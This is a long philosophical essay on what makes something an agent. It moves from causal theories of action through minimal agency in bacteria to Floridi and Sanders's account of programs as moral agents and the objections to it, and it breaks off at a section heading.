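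Like the watering mouth, these cases are a smaller problem for Himma's definition of an agent than for Davidson's account of acts, since the climber can also let go of ropes on purpose and so he is still an agent. The definition would go wrong only for a being whose intentions never produced anything except spasms that happened to bring about what it intended. To exclude such a being, we have to read "directly" as "in the right way", and then we need to know what the right way is.

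### Shepherd on control

Davidson despaired of spelling out how mental states must cause behavior for it to count as action. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) concludes that we should give up causal theories and start instead from the idea that an agent controls what it does. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) also starts from control, but uses it to repair the causal theory.

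Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. His intention caused the home run, but he had almost no control over it, because he could hardly ever do it again. For Shepherd, an agent has control to the extent that it would repeatedly succeed with the same plan in varied circumstances, such as when the ball comes in slightly faster or the batter's arms are a little more tired. Control is therefore a matter of degree. If a darts player aims at the bullseye a hundred times in such varied circumstances, he might hit it 11 times but land within an inch of it 46 times, so he has much more control over getting close than over hitting it.

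Shepherd then gives three conditions for a plan to cause behaviour in the right way on a particular occasion. The plan must be among the causes of the behaviour. The behaviour must match the plan about as closely as this agent's behaviour normally does in similar circumstances. And the causal route that produced the behaviour must lead to a match that close often enough when it is taken. The circumstances must be similar in the respects that matter, including how anxious or tired the agent is.

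On this account, the climber probably wasn't exercising control when he slipped. Fright might just as easily have made him freeze or tighten his grip, so it isn't a way he regularly carries out a plan to let go. But when he lets go on purpose, he can do it whether the rope is wet or dry, thick or thin.

Shepherd's account also avoids an objection to some similar proposals, which count a movement as an act only if a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. Erasmus Mayr used Sehon's example of a pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds, but would have moved it at the same speed if he had aimed at 69 or 71. The movement is plainly an act, so the proposals require too much precision. Shepherd's account requires only a sufficiently reliable match between plan and behaviour, which the pitcher has.

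Reliability may not be enough. Shepherd considers a climber whose grip is so loose that almost anything would make him drop the rope, and replies that the way he drops it may not fit his plan. But suppose he plans only to let go somehow, and his hand always opens when he is frightened. Fright would then reliably produce what he planned, and the account seems to imply that he exercised control. Shepherd accepts a similar result about an angel that is balanced on a pin and intends to fall, because any movement will do and success is sometimes easy. This is harder to accept about the climber, who would surely say that he lost his grip. Shepherd is willing to revise our ordinary notions somewhat to get more useful ones, so he might still accept that the climber exercised control. His account still improves on "directly", because it explains what is wrong with a lucky spasm.

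Shepherd accepts that a system can have control without being an agent, as engineers and biologists use the term. But for an *agent* to exercise control, he thinks it must have a state that represents something as to be done, and this state must belong to the agent as a whole, not just to a part of it such as its early visual system.

### What it takes to have a belief

Even if we knew exactly how mental states must cause movements, we could not tell which beings are agents without knowing which have those mental states. When a dog scratches at the back door to get out, it is natural to say that the dog wants to go out and believes that scratching will get somebody to open the door. Himma counts dogs as agents, so he presumably accepts something like this.

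According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held in 1982 that only human agents have beliefs and desires of the relevant kind, because having them requires competence in a language. Roughly, he thought that a believer must understand that a belief can be false, and that a creature can get this idea only by communicating with others. He also pointed out how hard it is to say what a dog believes. If a dog barks at an oak because it saw a cat run up there, it can't tell us, as a person could, whether it believes that the cat is in an oak or in the oldest tree in the garden.

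If Davidson is right, Himma's definition excludes dogs, and babies who can't yet talk. This is hard to accept, since a dog that runs downstairs seems to be doing something that a dog that falls downstairs is not. The point about the oak doesn't show that dogs have no beliefs. Our difficulty in putting a dog's belief into words may show only that dogs classify trees differently from us. Davidson's argument about error is more serious, but it is not obvious that a creature must have the idea of a mistake in order to make one.

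Most supporters of the causal theory are realists about mental states. They hold that a being has a belief or a desire only if it has the right internal states and these represent the world in the right way. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argue that we may credit an animal with such states when this best explains its behaviour. That can be hard to judge because, as Kim Sterelny points out, a drive sometimes explains what an animal does as well as a desire would. A thirsty dog might have a desire that represents water as something to get, or thirst might simply make it restless until it comes across some water and drinks. If it goes straight to a bowl that it saw someone fill an hour ago, a desire looks like the better explanation, because the dog seems to be combining what it wants with what it remembers. Realists can therefore count dogs as agents if the evidence supports it, and could count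 a machine as one for the same kind of reason. But whether a being is an agent depends on its internal states, which behaviour alone may not reveal.

On Daniel Dennett's view, more things count as having mental states. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an instrumentalist reading of his view, on which it is appropriate to ascribe mental states, and agency too, when doing so helps us predict behaviour. We can often guess a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to save its queen and knows that our bishop is attacking the queen. If that is enough, the program has the mental states that agents need, and there is no obvious obstacle to calling it an agent. Dennett does not think we should ascribe mental states to everything,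 since saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, would tell us nothing new about the lectern.

People tend to ascribe desires readily, even to simple shapes moving about in an animated film, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. A viewer might correctly predict that a triangle will chase a circle, but the triangle doesn't want anything. Dennett could reply that such predictions soon fail, since the triangle would follow the same course whatever we put in its way, whereas a dog would go round. This seems a good reply about the triangle, but it is less helpful with a chess program, which does respond to whatever we do. A realist might still deny that the program wants to win.

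An ordinary adult is an agent on all three views. The dog is not an agent for Davidson, probably is one for a realist, and certainly is one for Dennett. The chess program is an agent for Dennett, but its status is unclear for a realist. Two philosophers who disagree about the dog may therefore accept the same definition of an agent and disagree only about what a belief is. But Himma's wording fits realism better than instrumentalism, because it treats mental states as causes. If talk of a program's desire to save its queen is only a convenient way to predict its moves, it is unclear whether the program has a desire that could cause those moves.

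## The case that some agents have no mental states

Davidson, the realists and Dennett disagree about which beings have beliefs and desires, but their views are all compatible with the claim that every agent must have them. Other philosophers reject that claim. A bacterium that swims towards sugar presumably doesn't want the sugar or believe anything about it, but its swimming seems different from drifting on a current.

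The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the opposition into three claims of increasing strength. All three concern *representational* mental states. These states represent the world as being a certain way, as beliefs do, or represent something to be brought about, as desires do.

1. Some non-human beings act although they have no such states.
2. We can and should explain many human acts without mentioning such states.
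3. We can and should explain every act without mentioning them.

A single agent without mental states would refute Himma's definition of an agent, but an action performed without the relevant beliefs would not. A driver who changes gear without any belief about the gearstick still has plenty of other beliefs that can cause her to do things, so Himma would still count her as an agent. Her gear change is a problem for the causal theory of action, which is supposed to cover each thing she does.

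### Minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to define an agent without using words like "perceive" and "act", which they think a definition of agency should explain. They draw three conditions for agency from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm.

An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary, because its chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together.

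An agent must also be the source of its activity. Energy use is a poor measure of this, since a bird gliding on the wind uses very little energy and still seems to be doing something. The body's path doesn't settle it either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and one who falls drop in much the same way. But the diver pushed off, and so changed the conditions under which she and her surroundings affected each other. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent must be able to make such changes repeatedly, though it need not make them all the time.

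Last, the activity must be subject to a norm of the agent's own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because it can't violate the law of gravity. The tremor of Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's own body, but she can't succeed or fail at it, because it isn't directed at anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | An individual? | The source of the activity? | Follows its own norm? | An agent here? |
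|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on the kitten concerns only the warming. It may well be an agent a minute earlier, when it crawls to its mother.

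The most surprising part of this account is that something without a mind can have a norm or a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a living thing is always at risk of falling apart and stays in existence only through its own activity, so some conditions are good or bad for it, whatever an observer wants. But the fact that a living thing will fall apart unless it does something does not obviously mean that it ought to do it. A candle flame goes out when the wax is gone, and nobody thinks the flame has failed to do something it ought to have done.

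López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a similar point in *A Matter of Time*. They think stability is too weak a test of agency, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all maintain a stable pattern. This is a good objection to equating agency with persistence. It is less effective against Barandiaran and colleagues, who also require an agent to adjust its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. A flame doesn't meet this requirement, since it doesn't burn wax more slowly when little is left.

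A worker honeybee is a harder case for Barandiaran and colleagues. It often dies after stinging a mammal, because the barbed sting tears out of its body. Stinging looks like something the bee does for a purpose, but it doesn't help to sustain the bee. Perhaps the norm belongs to the colony. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for self-sustaining systems at several levels, and for norms that have no direct link to survival, but it would be odd if the bee were an agent when it fed and only a part of one when it stung.

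Other recent definitions require more than self-regulation. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that an agent must also anticipate possible futures and adjust its behaviour accordingly. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as something that can model what would result from its actions, including actions it doesn't perform. A being that can do this seems to represent those results, so this definition requires something close to the mental states that minimal agency was supposed to do without.

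### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It swims fairly straight when they all turn one way, but when some turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off again in a more or less random direction. It can't steer towards anything, but it tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising. It therefore swims for longer when it happens to be heading towards more sugar, and over time it ends up where there is more.

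Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium does this using only the rise and fall of a signal, with no information about places or distances. So it seems wrong to say it believes there is food over there. Yet it appears to meet all three conditions. It makes and repairs its own membrane, it changes how its flagella turn, and its chemistry runs down if it doesn't get food.

Some philosophers would reply that *E. coli* does have simple representational states. To tumble less when the sugar concentration is rising, it has to compare the present concentration with a recent one, so something in it must carry information about sugar. *Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) notes, in discussing bees, that Fred Dretske thought informational states can be intentional states. If he is right about bacteria too, *E. coli* is no counterexample to Himma, who could add it to his list of agents.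 But a fuel gauge also carries information, and a car has no beliefs about its fuel. Most people who deny that bacteria have beliefs would require more than a reliable signal, such as the ability to combine pieces of information and draw a conclusion.

*Natural Agency* (2017) responds to this difficulty by separating agency from thought. If only thinking beings can be agents, we have to say either that bacteria are mere automata or that they think. Neither seems right, since bacteria adapt too well to be mere automata and are too limited to think. Biologists have also been moving in the opposite direction lately. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) ask what makes it possible to describe any system, evolved or engineered, as intelligent or intentional, and they want experiments rather than traditional usage to settle the question. On an approach like theirs, a bacterium might turn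 out to be an agent with a mind of sorts.

Research on how bacteria swim complicates this case. In 1969 Julius Adler published evidence that bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food and ignore some that they can. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, many biologists concluded that the chemical attracts the bacterium by exciting its sensors, whatever the state of its metabolism. Swimming up a gradient of useless chemical is at least a clear example of failure. But it suggests that a mechanism inside the bacterium controls the swimming however the whole organism is doing, much as a spinal reflex makes a leg jerk. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must regulate itself as a whole, and they leave the status of reflexes open.

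Their example in the table avoids this problem because it is a bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports growing evidence that such bacteria exist and that metabolism may be the main control on swimming in some of them, as well as signs of a similar influence in the species Adler studied. So whether a given bacterium is a minimal agent depends partly on chemistry that biologists are still working out.

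### Machines and borrowed goals

A robot vacuum cleaner's motor and casing don't depend on its activity for their existence, even though it too seems to look after itself when it drives back to its dock to recharge. It can spend a year in a cupboard without falling apart. Its manufacturer decided that it should return to the dock. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system isn't a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function it has to optimise. This condition excludes present machines, including the programs that their makers call agents.

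The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes minimal agency to require *metabolic* self-maintenance. The original proposal is broader. It holds that being alive is enough for agency, at least where survival takes active regulation, but isn't necessary. Habits might sustain one another as chemical reactions do in a cell, and Barandiaran and colleagues think robots could be a good place to look for this. But in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and hold that any agency machines appear to have reflects that of their makers.

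A bacterium's tendencies may be no more its own than a vacuum cleaner's, since natural selection gave the bacterium its tendencies just as an engineer gave the vacuum cleaner its own. O'Brien argues that if biology or a designer supplies a creature's desires and its surroundings determine when they take effect, the creature has very little independence and is a "site" of causal processes rather than a source of them. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a norm is the bacterium's own, whatever the norm's history, because the bacterium as it is now will die if it fails to meet the norm often enough. This seems a fair answer about whose norm it is, but O'Brien also requires an agent to be able to resist the desires it was given, and a bacterium can't.

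### Whether agency explains anything in biology

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that calling a bacterium an agent adds nothing once we know how its receptors and flagella work. They say that proponents of biological agency regard it as something that physiological mechanisms, developmental mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain, and they find this view theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they think that explaining an organism's behavior by its agency is like explaining life by a "vital force", because neither explains how anything works. DiFrisco adds that the word "agency" gets its meaning from talk about human intentions and deliberation, and that talk of an organism's "decisions" is shorthand for a mechanism.

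Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine that she does not mean a spooky force. With Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, she defines agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating itself in response to its conditions, and she regards the claim that organisms have this capacity as a testable hypothesis. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is too broad. He agrees that it would take strong evidence to show that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency.

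The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha objects, also in Quanta Magazine, that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. He also distinguishes the claim that organisms *are* agents from the claim that they behave *as if* they were. Much of the evidence that agency is a useful concept supports only the second claim. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than a full account of the steps and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. But such explanations can have these advantages even if the goal is a fiction, as Dennett's critics say about the chess program.

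Bacteria may still be minimal agents despite this criticism. If Barandiaran and colleagues' definition is clear, *E. coli* either satisfies it or doesn't, whether or not biologists need the word "agency". But the criticism does show that the definition requires less than most people associate with the word.

### Skilled driving and jazz

The second claim is about people, who certainly have mental states. An experienced driver on her usual route brakes, steers and changes gear while thinking about something else. A jazz pianist responds to the drummer's unexpected accent before he could have formed a plan to. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus call this *skilled coping*, and hold that the situation itself prompts the right response in a skilled person, without deliberation.

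According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument usually has three parts. First, if a mental representation lay behind each of a skilled driver's movements, she would need an implausible number of very specific representations and a great deal of processing to use them. Second, philosophers have no generally accepted account of mental representation. Third, we can explain her skill without mental representations, by citing her trained dispositions and the features of the road that guide her.

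The point about the lack of an accepted account is weak. Philosophers have no generally accepted account of causation either, yet few conclude that we should explain driving without it. The point about numbers is stronger, but defenders of the causal theory have two answers. One is that beliefs and desires can guide people who aren't thinking about them, like the cyclist on her way to work. The other is that much of the detail comes from *motor schemata*, stored routines for moving the body that start automatically when they serve something the person intends. For example, a driver intends to drive to work, and a stored routine controls how she changes gear.

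Standing intentions do seem to matter. The pianist's answer to the drummer was quick, but he had agreed to play this tune with these people, and he wouldn't have played that phrase if he had thought the band was still tuning up.

However, an intention to play the tune doesn't explain why he played *this* phrase. Defenders attribute that to routines, which aren't beliefs, desires or intentions, so Dreyfus is right about much of skilled performance. It doesn't follow that the performance is an act without mental states, because on Davidson's criterion it is enough that the pianist is intentionally improvising, even if he has no intention about the particular notes. The examples show that mental states needn't control an act in detail. To support the second claim, an opponent would need a case of skilled action that no standing intention started or could stop, and it is hard to think of one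 that wouldn't look more like a tic than an action.

### Planning for next year

More radical philosophers, including Anthony Chemero, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, extend the argument to all acts. They expect that we will eventually be able to explain everything agents do in terms of their bodies, skills and engagement with the world.

The main difficulty is that people also act for the sake of things that are not around them. A woman gives up her job to study medicine because she wants to be a surgeon in ten years. Nothing in her present surroundings can play the part that the road plays for the driver, since the operating theatre she will work in may not exist yet. Even if she never gets a place at medical school, her plan will still have made her give up her job. The natural explanation is that she represents a future she hopes to bring about. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call problems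 of this kind "representation-hungry", and reasoning about abstract ideas or about what would have happened otherwise seems to be of the same kind.

A defender of the radical view could point out that people do much of their planning with diaries, timetables and reminders from friends, which reduce what they have to keep in mind. But a diary entry such as "Entrance exam, 9 a.m." helps only someone who understands what the words are about, and the entry is itself a representation, even if it isn't a mental one. Until someone explains such cases in the way the radicals expect, there is little reason to accept the third claim.

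### Acid and zinc

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, also conclude that some agents have no minds, but they argue from what it means to act rather than from goals or self-maintenance in simple organisms. They hold that to act is to cause an event.

On their view, a man who wiggles his toes causes the *result* of his act, namely that his toes wiggle. They reject the idea that he causes the act itself, for much the same reason as Davidson did. His toes can wiggle without his wiggling them, and then he has not acted. The difference is easy to miss because we use "wiggle" and "move" both for what a person does to his toes and for what the toes do.

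On this account many agents aren't alive, such as the oxygen that rusts iron and the acid that dissolves zinc. Richard Taylor objected that it is never *up to* the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid can't choose whether to use its power, and that it is an agent because it has the power and uses it. A man who drops the zinc into the acid is a different kind of agent because he can choose, and can choose for a reason. Alvarez and Hyman deny that their view implies that matter has purposes, since intentional agency is only one special kind of agency.

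Taylor also thought inanimate things were passive, always acted upon. Alvarez and Hyman answer that a thing is active or passive relative to a particular action, as a boxer is active in throwing one punch and passive in taking the next. They add that volcanoes and radium don't seem passive at all.

Their account captures a real contrast between causing a change and undergoing one, but this differs from the contrast between a kick and a knee jerk. Suppose a gust of wind throws a man against a shop window and the window breaks. He broke it in the sense that a flying branch might have, so he caused an event. Alvarez and Hyman can't exclude him as an agent just because the wind made him do it, since they allow that inanimate agents are always caused to cause things. Nor can they exclude him because he didn't mean to, since they hold that some human actions aren't intentional under any description.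 So they would probably have to say that he acted, even though being thrown by the wind is a clear example of something that merely happens to a person.

The acid does something only in the sense in which the man broke the window, not in the sense at issue. If we coat the zinc with wax, the acid stays where it is, and it hasn't failed at anything. Like the gas in the table, it gets its shape from its container. We could equally well say that the zinc uses up the acid. A bacterium is different in all these respects, so we can accept that bacteria are agents without accepting that acids are.

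### Several kinds of agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the causal theory might describe only intentional agency and the unintentional acts that depend on it, such as alerting a burglar by turning on a light. Bacteria could then have a more basic kind of agency without being a counterexample to the theory.

This proposal is attractive, but to accept it Himma would have to present his definition, which says what *any* agent must be like, as a definition of an intentional agent. He would also have to reconsider whether a tree is an agent. Growing leaves may not be an act, but a tree that closes its leaf pores in a drought is regulating its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that keeps it alive, so it probably qualifies as a minimal agent.

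The offer also doesn't affect the second and third claims, because they concern human acts, which the causal theory is supposed to explain on any view. And it leaves open what the several kinds of agency have in common. O'Brien doubts that even a category containing both bees and adult humans would be useful, since there would be so little of interest to say about all its members. A category that also contained bacteria would be less useful still, and if it contained acids, we could say little more about all its members than that they cause things.

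*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (McAdam 2007) argues that agents have in common a basic power to start and control their own movements. Bears and giraffes have this power, and McAdam thinks deliberate human action depends on it. According to the causal theory, mental states move the body, but this doesn't explain why the *person* counts as moving, when the states are only parts or conditions of her. McAdam compares a football team, which scores a touchdown when one of its players carries the ball over the line. The run counts as the team's doing because of the player's role in the team. Similarly, McAdam says, a movement caused by desire is the animal's own because the function of desire is to direct the animal towards its good.

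If this is right, the more basic kind of agency is part of the intentional kind, and a causal theory that omits it is an incomplete account of human action. McAdam's idea might also help with the climber whose fright loosened his grip, since a desire isn't supposed to move his hand by frightening him. But McAdam keeps mental states in the account of human action, and offers the idea as a repair to the causal theory rather than a replacement.

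### Whether the dispute is about words

If a causal theorist and a defender of minimal agency stopped using the word "agent", they could still agree that *E. coli* maintains itself, adjusts its swimming and has no beliefs. Their dispute is only about the word if they would then have nothing left to disagree about.

Some of the disagreement over whether agents need mental states probably comes from asking different questions. *Interrogating artificial agency* observes that biologically inspired approaches start from agents and ask how a whole system relates to its environment, whereas most philosophers of action start from actions. Davidson asked what makes an event an act, and his examples were people who flip switches and spill coffee, while Barandiaran and colleagues asked what makes a system an agent, and their examples included cells. They drew the boundary of agency in different places,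 but neither has to be wrong.

But other disagreements would remain if everyone stopped using the word. Dreyfus and his opponents would still disagree about what guides a pianist's hands, which is partly a question for psychologists. McAdam would still say that the causal theory doesn't explain how a person, as opposed to something in her, moves her arm. DiFrisco and Sultan would still disagree about whether biologists learn anything from looking at organisms as wholes that regulate themselves.

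The choice of definition also matters in practice for companies, though not for bacteria, since nobody proposes to blame bacteria. Under Himma's definition, a company without mental states is not an agent. A less demanding definition may count it as one because it signs contracts, changes its plans when they fail and takes steps to stay in business.

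## Computer programs as agents: Floridi and Sanders and their critics

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) count both a program that learns from its mistakes and a company that changes its plans when they fail as agents. They consider either one a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call their subject "mind-less morality" because they think something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility for what it does.

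Floridi and Sanders had two reasons for wanting to count some programs as moral agents. First, environmental philosophers had argued for decades that many things besides people are moral patients, but hardly anyone had asked whether things besides people could be moral agents too. Second, when software causes harm, often no single person is to blame. A team writes it, partly from other people's components, managers and testers influence the result, and the program may keep changing after its makers have finished it.

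### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders imagine three people talking about something that is probably a car. One mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, another its replacement engine and worn leather, and the third its fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. They are describing the same object but have chosen to observe different features. A *level of abstraction* is such a set of features, together with the values each feature can take. One level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes all the other's features and some more.

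On this view, a thing is or isn't an agent only at a given level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency arbitrary. Once we fix the level, whether the thing is an agent depends on how it behaves, and some levels suit a given purpose better than others because they explain more or fit the evidence better.

At a level where we observe only whether something brings about a change, an earthquake is as much an agent as a person is, and so is the acid that dissolves zinc. Floridi and Sanders conclude that this level leaves out too much, and they add three criteria. These concern a system's *state* (the values of its observed features at a given time) and the *transition rules* that take it from one state to the next.

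- A system is *interactive* if it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- It is *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus from outside. Moral philosophers usually mean something much more demanding by "autonomy", such as governing one's own life.
- It is *adaptive* if its interactions can change its transition rules, so that it may later respond differently to the same stimulus.

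An agent must meet all three criteria at the level in question.

### A thermostat and a spam filter

Suppose we observe the temperature of a room and whether the heating is on. An ordinary thermostat is interactive at this level, since it and the room affect each other. But it turns the heating on only when the temperature falls, and always at the same point, so it is neither autonomous nor adaptive. If we observe only the switch, the thermostat seems to turn itself on and off unprompted. It then counts as autonomous but no longer as interactive, so it still isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders think a more advanced thermostat could be one, such as a hospital device that monitors patients' well-being and can revise its own criteria for turning the heating up or down.

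A spam filter that learns is a harder case. Its user marks some messages as junk and moves others out of the junk folder, and over a few weeks the filter gets better at telling them apart. Suppose it also re-sorts old messages overnight, when no mail is coming in. To the user, who sees which messages arrive and where they go, the filter is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, so it is an agent. But a programmer who can also see the code may disagree.

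Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that Donald Michie described in 1961, plays noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each box contains colored beads that stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator leaves out the beads taken during the game. If the game is a draw, the operator puts back two beads for each one taken, and if Menace wins, four.

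Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, but someone who watches hundreds will see it lose less and less often until it never loses, so at that level it is adaptive. Someone who can also look into the boxes will see that the rules for drawing and replacing beads never change. Only the number of beads changes, and that is part of Menace's state. At this lower level, Menace isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

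The spam filter is similar. Suppose it keeps a score for each word, adds up the scores of the words in every message, and raises some scores when the user marks a message as junk. The user sees a change in how the filter sorts messages, while the programmer sees fixed rules for using and updating a list of scores.

| System | What we observe | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptive? | Agent at this level? |
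|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature and switch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Switch only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Learning spam filter | Messages and where they end up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning spam filter | The same, plus code and stored scores | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent a moral agent if it is capable of such an action. In their main example, we watch two agents in a hospital without knowing what they are. Both respond to a patient's condition, make decisions without waiting for a prompt and revise their methods as they learn which treatments work. One kills the patient and the other cures her. We then learn that one is a human being and the other is a program. They argue that if we couldn't tell which was which, we should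 accept that both are moral agents.

This argument is weak as it stands. If a shopper can't tell a forged banknote from a real one at arm's length, it doesn't follow that the forgery is money. The argument depends on the example leaving out nothing relevant, and Himma would say that it leaves out whether either agent knew that killing is wrong. Floridi and Sanders answer that we have no guaranteed access to anybody's mental states, so we should rely on what we can observe. But we can usually observe more than the example allows, for instance by asking each agent why it did what it did.

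To say whether a moral agent is good or evil, Floridi and Sanders use a *threshold function*, *f*, which takes the values of the observed features, *x*, and returns a single value. People choose a limit for that value, called the tolerance, *t*. The agent is morally good as long as *f*(*x*) ≤ *t*, and morally evil if some action makes *f*(*x*) exceed *t*.

For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. Suppose the tolerance is 2 per cent and the filter handles 1,000 messages a month. If it misfiles 15 of them, the value is 1.5 per cent and the filter is good. If it misfiles 30 the next month, the value is 3 per cent and the filter is evil.

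Whether a program counts as morally good depends largely on the tolerance, which Floridi and Sanders say people set using their ethical judgement. Choosing the function takes judgement too. A simple percentage treats a lost job offer like an advertisement that slips through, though a more careful function could give the job offer more weight. In an example they admit is somewhat contrived, a computer game that plays as Menace does counts as unethical if it still loses after enough practice, because a game that is too easy to win might not sell. That looks like a commercial standard rather than a moral one. Almost any standard of performance can be written as a threshold, so we can't tell from that form which standards are moral.

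### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. They say that it can be *accountable* without being *responsible*, but they use "accountable" in a special sense: an agent is accountable for something morally good or evil if it is the source of it. To be responsible as well, the agent needs the right intentional states, and it can then be praised or blamed. Ordinarily, we hold people accountable by asking them to justify themselves or by blaming them. Their kind of accountability is closer to what an engineer finds when she traces an accident to a faulty valve, except that the source has to be an agent.

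A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, although the dog is only playing a game and deserves no moral credit. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. Floridi and Sanders think that he was the source of the evil but not responsible for it, and that this is what makes his story tragic. They also point out that parents tell small children they have done wrong long before the children are responsible for anything.

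These examples show that we can evaluate what someone did without blaming them, but they give less support to the claim that the dog and the child are moral agents. Unlike people who correct a spam filter, parents correct a toddler partly to help her understand why hitting is wrong.

Floridi and Sanders suggest that if a program does harm, we should monitor and modify it, disconnect it from other systems or, as a last resort, delete it. They say this would not be punishment, just as raising a river's banks does not punish the river. That seems right, but we respond to a river in much the same way even though it is not an agent by their criteria, so it is unclear what we gain by calling the program a moral agent. They answer that we gain a way to evaluate and correct its conduct without first having to find somebody to blame.

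### The same filter on two accounts

For Floridi and Sanders, the spam filter is a moral agent at the user's level of abstraction, since losing a message can harm someone. On Himma's account, it is an agent only if it has intentional states, such as beliefs or desires, that can cause what it does, and a list of word scores doesn't look much like either. Even if the filter were an agent, it would have no concept of wrongness, so it still wouldn't be a moral agent.

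Most of this disagreement is about how to use the term "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders use it for an agent that can be a source of good or evil, and Himma uses it for an agent that has duties and is responsible for fulfilling them. If both sides stopped using the term, they could agree that the filter learns, that it lost an important message, that this was bad, and that somebody should repair the filter but nobody should blame it.

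At least two disagreements would remain. Himma thinks that moral standards govern only beings that are responsible under them, whereas Floridi and Sanders think that we can prescribe conduct to agents that are not responsible. They examine the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics for computing professionals and find that most of its rules make sense for programs. But a program can comply with a rule without having a duty to. A car can comply with a rule about exhaust fumes, for example, but the manufacturer has the duty to make sure that it does.

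Himma also disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about whether being an agent is relative to a level of abstraction. On Himma's definition, a dog that wants a bone and digs it up is an agent regardless of which features anyone chooses to observe. Floridi and Sanders deny that anything is an agent regardless of that choice.

### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) objects that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the level at which Menace's defenders look for moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's own method against them. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, and ask whether the program can modify the table that controls its behaviour. If it can't, they argue, the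 designer's view shows how it differs from a human agent, so it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They hold that the designer retains a strong responsibility even if the program can modify the whole table and meets the conditions for moral agency set out in 2004.

Floridi and Sanders could reply that the designer's view is unfair to programs. If we could observe every cell in a woman's brain, we might find that each change in how she makes decisions followed from fixed laws of physics. She would then fail the test of adaptability, as Menace does once we can see into its boxes. But they accept a level as suitable only if ordinary human beings qualify as moral agents at that level. They would therefore have to reject such a low level for her, and it seems only fair to reject it for programs too.

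This is a good reply to the claim that a program can't be an agent because its code is simple to follow. But it also suggests that the test is flawed, if a person could fail it merely because we had learned more about her. Himma's definition does not have this consequence, because she could still want soup and heat some up for that reason, however much we learned about how her brain works.

A practical difficulty also arises when users learn more about a program. Suppose a filter deletes a job offer, and its maker publishes the code the next day. The filter was accountable, in the special sense, at the level its users could adopt before the code was published, but it may not be at the level they can adopt afterwards, even though nothing about the deletion has changed. We could insist on the earlier level, but we would need a reason to prefer it besides the fact that users had less information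 then.

### Harm without a wrongdoer

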